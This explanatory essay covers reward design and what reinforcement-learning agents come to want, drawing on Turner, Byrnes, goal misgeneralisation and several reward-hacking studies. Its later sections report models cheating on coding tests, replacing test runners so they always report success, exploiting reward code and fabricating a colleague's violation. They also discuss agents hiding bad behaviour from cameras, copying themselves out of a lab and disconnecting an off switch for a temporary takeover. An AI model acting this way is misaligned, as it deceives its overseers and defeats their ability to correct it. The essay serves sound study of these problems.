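Convergence theorems are the strongest argument that the formula decides what the agent comes to want. They give conditions under which a learning procedure is certain to reach an optimal policy. For Q-learning with a table, the learner must keep trying every action in every state and shrink its adjustments at a suitable rate. The three-tile robot can meet both conditions, since it has only 56 combinations of floor and action. After enough training under the one-sided gain score, it will dirty tiles so that it can clean them again, whatever habits it started with.

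Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents in the real world never meet such conditions. He imagines an enormously rewarding drug on the other side of the world. A procedure that calculated the value of every state would pass the drug's value back from state to state until the agent set off to find it. People don't go looking for the drug because they have never tried it. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

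The theorems also cover only the environment in which the agent learns. For example, a table with 56 entries for a three-tile floor has no entries for a floor with four tiles.

### Reward as a cause of habits

Turner proposes thinking of reward as something that changes an agent rather than something the agent wants. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Before each press, the robot has recognised some rubbish, gripped it and found the bin, so training strengthens those routines. Later the robot may work out that the button causes these changes in it. It still has no reason to seize the button, because no thought about the button has ever led to a press. If the robot cares about binning rubbish, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to do something else.

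Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't specifically favour agents that care about reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much reward as one that seeks reward itself. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't pursue that as their aim.

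Suppose the robot starts by copying a careful human cleaner and never dirties a tile during training. The one-sided score and the plain gain score then give exactly the same rewards, so by his argument they strengthen the same habits. The best policy under the one-sided score is to keep making messes, but a robot trained this way has received no reward for doing so.

Turner's claim is narrower than his title suggests, because it covers only methods that adjust a policy directly, by making actions more or less likely in particular situations. He grants that people seem to value reward to some degree, and that training on many unrelated tasks might strengthen reward-seeking because reward is all the tasks have in common. He also says he hadn't analysed models that learn from text before reinforcement learning starts. The first commenter on Turner's post accepts that learned policies probably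 don't purely optimise anything, but doubts that they depart from pure optimisation in the particular ways he describes, since developers search for policies that earn a lot of reward.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "goal" to mean both a state the agent tries to bring about, such as a clean floor, and the measure of success used in learning. Reward can be a goal in the second sense without being one in the first. For an agent that has stopped learning, only the first sense still matters. An agent that keeps learning also has to weigh a known good option against trying something new, which seems to require a common measure of success. Turner could reply that the learning procedure can use such a measure without the agent caring about it.

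### A learned judge of plans

Turner says less about a second part of many agents. In *actor-critic* methods, the agent learns a value function, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Steve Byrnes stresses in *Reward Function Design* that such an agent uses this learned estimate when it plans ahead. The reward formula is applied only after the agent has acted.

The reward function and the agent's learned values can therefore rate an untried plan differently. In Byrnes's example, a person never takes an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blunts the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is good for the person, but a designer who relied on the reward function would have lost control of the result.

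If an agent tries a bad plan and scores badly, training can correct its estimate of that plan for next time. Byrnes points out that this correction comes too late if, for example, the agent has already copied itself out of the laboratory.

The distinction also shows how the level score and the gain score could produce different wants. With γ at 0.9, both scores rank all policies identically over endless runs, so a perfectly trained robot behaves the same way under either, but the critics learn different numbers.

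| Floor at the start | Value under the level score | Value under the gain score |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean tiles | 30 | 0 |
| Three dirty tiles | 24.39 | 2.71 |

The robot now has to choose between working in a clean room and a dirty one, a choice neither formula has ever scored. If it uses its critic to decide, it picks the clean room after training on levels and the dirty room after training on gains. The gain-trained robot still won't dirty a clean floor, but it prefers to be where there is dirt to remove.

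The earlier comparisons of level and gain scores by Chen, Hu, Zhang and their colleagues measured how well agents did their tasks, so they don't test this prediction. A direct test would train one robot with each score until both behaved equally well, and then offer both the choice of rooms.

More training brings an agent's learned values closer to the reward, including any mistakes in the reward, so Byrnes doesn't think it is a simple cure. An agent rewarded for human approval might eventually discover that it could force people to approve by kidnapping their families. Stopping training early avoids some of this but leaves the agent with whatever values its early experience happened to produce. Byrnes considers a fixed stopping time too crude and offers no full solution.

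Byrnes also objects to rewards that depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world, which includes all four floor formulas. Suppose a camera covers two of the three tiles, and the formula subtracts a point whenever the camera records new dirt. A robot that aims not to dirty tiles and a robot that aims only not to dirty them on camera earn the same reward whenever they work in view, but the second earns more elsewhere if dirtying a tile saves effort. Byrnes expects this kind of training to produce agents that hide bad behaviour. His forecast is about systems nobody has built yet, though he extends it to language models that get most of their competence from reinforcement learning.

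### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The formula had correctly rewarded getting the coin, but in every training level the agents could get it by running right.

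The opposite fault, a formula that rewards something nobody wanted, has received more attention since. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research on whether an agent that learns one way to exploit its reward also learns others. Some of this research gave language models a series of tasks that were progressively easier to exploit, up to tasks where they could tamper with the reward itself. In other research, models trained on examples of harmless cheating found new ways to cheat in other settings.

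### What models take away from rewards they can cheat

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned in unrelated settings. Outsiders couldn't inspect Anthropic's model or its training tasks, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

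They rewarded the models for passing the tests on programming problems, and left three loopholes open. For example, a model could end the program before the tests ran, which counted as a pass. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles that described the loopholes. In most runs, the model learned to cheat, but neither of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did so from the articles alone.

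The overall rate of wider misalignment ranged from 2% to 15% in the tabulated runs, and much of it came from one scenario. In that scenario, a model working as a trading assistant can expand its own role by fabricating a violation by a human colleague. One model did so in 71% of trials and another never did. Training on the articles also raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't explain all of it.

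In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on a wider range of tasks and let them find the loopholes themselves. GPT-OSS sometimes replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. After training, both models also cheated more on tasks unlike those they had trained on, including a chess game against a strong program. But their scores on six tests of misalignment adapted from Anthropic's stayed near zero, even when the prompt described cheating as evil and the model learned to cheat anyway.

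The models didn't act like general reward seekers either. In a maze task, they could search the files for the code that calculated the reward and exploit it. They seldom looked, but when they found the code, they exploited it successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. This fits Turner's view better than the view that reward becomes the agent's aim, though the researchers warn that their training may have been too short or too narrow to produce anything stronger. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on written examples instead.

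The most telling experiment for the present question held the reward fixed and changed what surrounded it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution failed and only cheating passed. They compared three ways of training it:

- With no further preparation, the model learned to cheat and became more misaligned as it did so.
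- With a prompt saying that cheating was acceptable here, it also learned to cheat, but was about as well behaved elsewhere as models that never cheated.
- After training on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as helpful to developers, it learned to cheat faster and became the most misaligned of all.

On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, the five unprepared runs that cheated scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55. By the end, the models in both groups cheated nearly all the time. They had the same reward and used the same trick, but they differed in what else they had learned.

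The third result is odd because the documents appeared to have worked. When questioned, the model spoke well of cheating and kept to that view when challenged. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents couldn't undo a link between cheating and bad character that the model had already learned in earlier training, and may have strengthened it. Documents that created a new link did affect the model's later answers. After reading that cheaters favour judging acts by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat judged acts that way more often when asked moral questions.

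These results come from one model and one set of tasks, and another language model did the grading. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from the soothing prompt, so it doesn't always help. Still, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that a formula alone determines what an agent comes to want. A designer also has to know what the agent brings to training.

### Any behaviour maximises something

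Some researchers have hoped to predict what capable agents will want without looking at their training. According to *coherence arguments*, an agent whose preferences break certain rules will waste resources by its own standards, so a capable agent should act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. This does not by itself show that the agent will pursue some state of the world and push aside whatever stands in the way.

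In Byrnes's summary, the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that the conclusion about behaviour follows only if the agent has preferences over future states. If an agent may have preferences over whole histories, any behaviour can be the best way to satisfy them. The same construction that made the reward hypothesis trivially true applies here. It gives the agent a point for each action its policy would take anyway, so a robot that twitches for ever maximises its utility.

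*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this as technically sound but holds that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. One possible connection is simplicity. For a floor of twenty tiles, a function that rewards whatever the robot already does needs about a million entries, one for each state, whereas "count the clean tiles" takes four words. If such a short description accounts for everything the robot does, it probably also predicts what the robot will do on a new floor, which the long list can't do. But this relies on an assumption about what training tends to produce, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

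Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defends a weaker claim, that coherence pushes agents towards goals but does not guarantee that they have any. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that coherence alone does not rule out any behaviour.

### Would the robot pay to go round again?

The usual evidence of incoherence is a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but leave it where it began with less money. A robot with the one-sided gain score seems easy to exploit this way. Suppose it can't dirty tiles itself, but a neighbour will dirty one for a fee of 0.5 points. Starting from a clean floor, the robot pays 0.5, cleans the tile on the next step and earns 1, which is worth 0.9 at the time it pays. It counts this as a gain of 0.4, so it pays again. After ten rounds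 the floor is as clean as it was at the start, and the neighbour has collected 5 points.

Another robot really does have circular preferences about states. One tile is dirty, and this robot cares only about which tile is dirty and how many points it has left. It prefers the dirt on the left to the middle, in the middle to the right, and on the right to the left, and it gives up 0.1 points for each improvement. After three trades, the dirt is back where it started and the robot has 0.3 fewer points.

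Offering each robot the whole tour as a single choice distinguishes the two. The second robot can keep its points and leave the dirt alone, or give up 0.3 points and end with the same dirt. It refuses the tour, although it accepts every step when the steps come one at a time, so it is exploitable by its own standard. The first robot accepts the tour whether it is offered whole or in steps. Its preferences between runs can't be circular, because the formula gives every run a single number, so the money pump shows only that it values the moves.

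Byrnes makes the same point with a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another. The customer looks foolish if they want a good pizza, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run. The discussion of Grace's essay at AI Impacts gives a more ordinary example, in which an airline boasts of having money-pumped a passenger who paid to fly out and then paid to fly home.

A money pump can also occur in an agent's own reasoning, without a trader. An agent that compares three options and finds each better than the last may go on comparing them forever, losing time to think. The robot with circular preferences is vulnerable to this too, but the loop-loving robot is not, because it can compare its plans, settle on the best one and then start paying.

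The owner is still worse off, because the neighbour has the fees and a tile is dirty half the time. Whether the robot counts as exploitable depends on whose standard is used, and by the owner's standard the one-sided formula is as bad as before. Under the plain gain score, the neighbour has nothing to sell, since the robot never gains from a round of dirtying and cleaning.

### In control throughout, or only at the end

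If coherence allows preferences over histories, a designer might use them to make an agent easier to correct, as Byrnes proposed in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. His simplified agent wants to make paperclips. It judges how well each plan matches two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and combines the two judgements to choose a plan. The word "remain" matters because an agent that wanted humans only to *end up* in control could take power now and hand it back later.

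A critical comment headed *consequentialism and corrigibility* asks anyone who believes in such a proposal to write it down in mathematics for a toy environment. The floor robot is an easy first attempt if it has an off switch that it can disconnect and reconnect. The owner plans to pause the robot for four steps, and working through the pause would earn it 5 extra points for cleaning. One formula scores the change in the owner's control, subtracting 10 points when the robot disconnects the switch and returning them when it reconnects it. The other scores the level of control, subtracting 10 points for every step that the switch is disconnected. Without discounting, the totals are as follows.

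| Plan | Gain score for control | Level score for control |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0 | 0 |
| Disconnect it for four steps, then reconnect it | 5 − 10 + 10 = 5 | 5 − 40 = −35 |
| Disconnect it for the last four steps | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 40 = −35 |

The gain score depends only on whether the owner ends in control, because the intermediate gains and losses cancel, so an agent maximizing it would choose the temporary takeover. The level score captures the requirement that the owner "remain" in control. A loss weight above 1 would also work if it were large enough. Here, where reconnecting earns back 10 points, the penalty for disconnecting would have to exceed 15 points.

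This answers the critic's objection only in the case of a switch. A robot could leave the switch connected and persuade the owner never to use it, and there is no agreed formula for that kind of persuasion. The penalty is also finite, so a large enough reward for cleaning would outweigh it. Preferences over histories aren't safe in themselves, either. The loop-loving robot has such preferences, and switching it off would prevent all its future loops.

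Byrnes's sketch needs no formula because it relies on the agent's learned concept of control. He thinks that people manage with such loosely defined concepts all the time, and that a future AI could too. But training then has to give the agent the right concept and make the agent care about it. The experiments on cheating show how hard it is to predict either result from a model's descriptions of itself.

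The remaining objection is that capable agents will come to care only about outcomes. Developers often reward a finished job, such as code that passes its tests, and ignore how the agent got there. An agent that cares about both outcomes and how it reaches them might also come to treat the second concern as an obstacle to the first, and look for ways round it. Byrnes accepts much of this. He sees very good reasons to expect powerful AI to act on preferences about the distant future, and criticises people who think it never will. He proposes an agent that has such preferences alongside others.

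The strength of the drift depends on what developers select for. If owners compare cleaning robots only by the state of the floor at closing time, a robot that disconnects its switch at noon and reconnects it by five will win. If owners also check the switch during the day and can detect the disconnection, they will choose a different robot.
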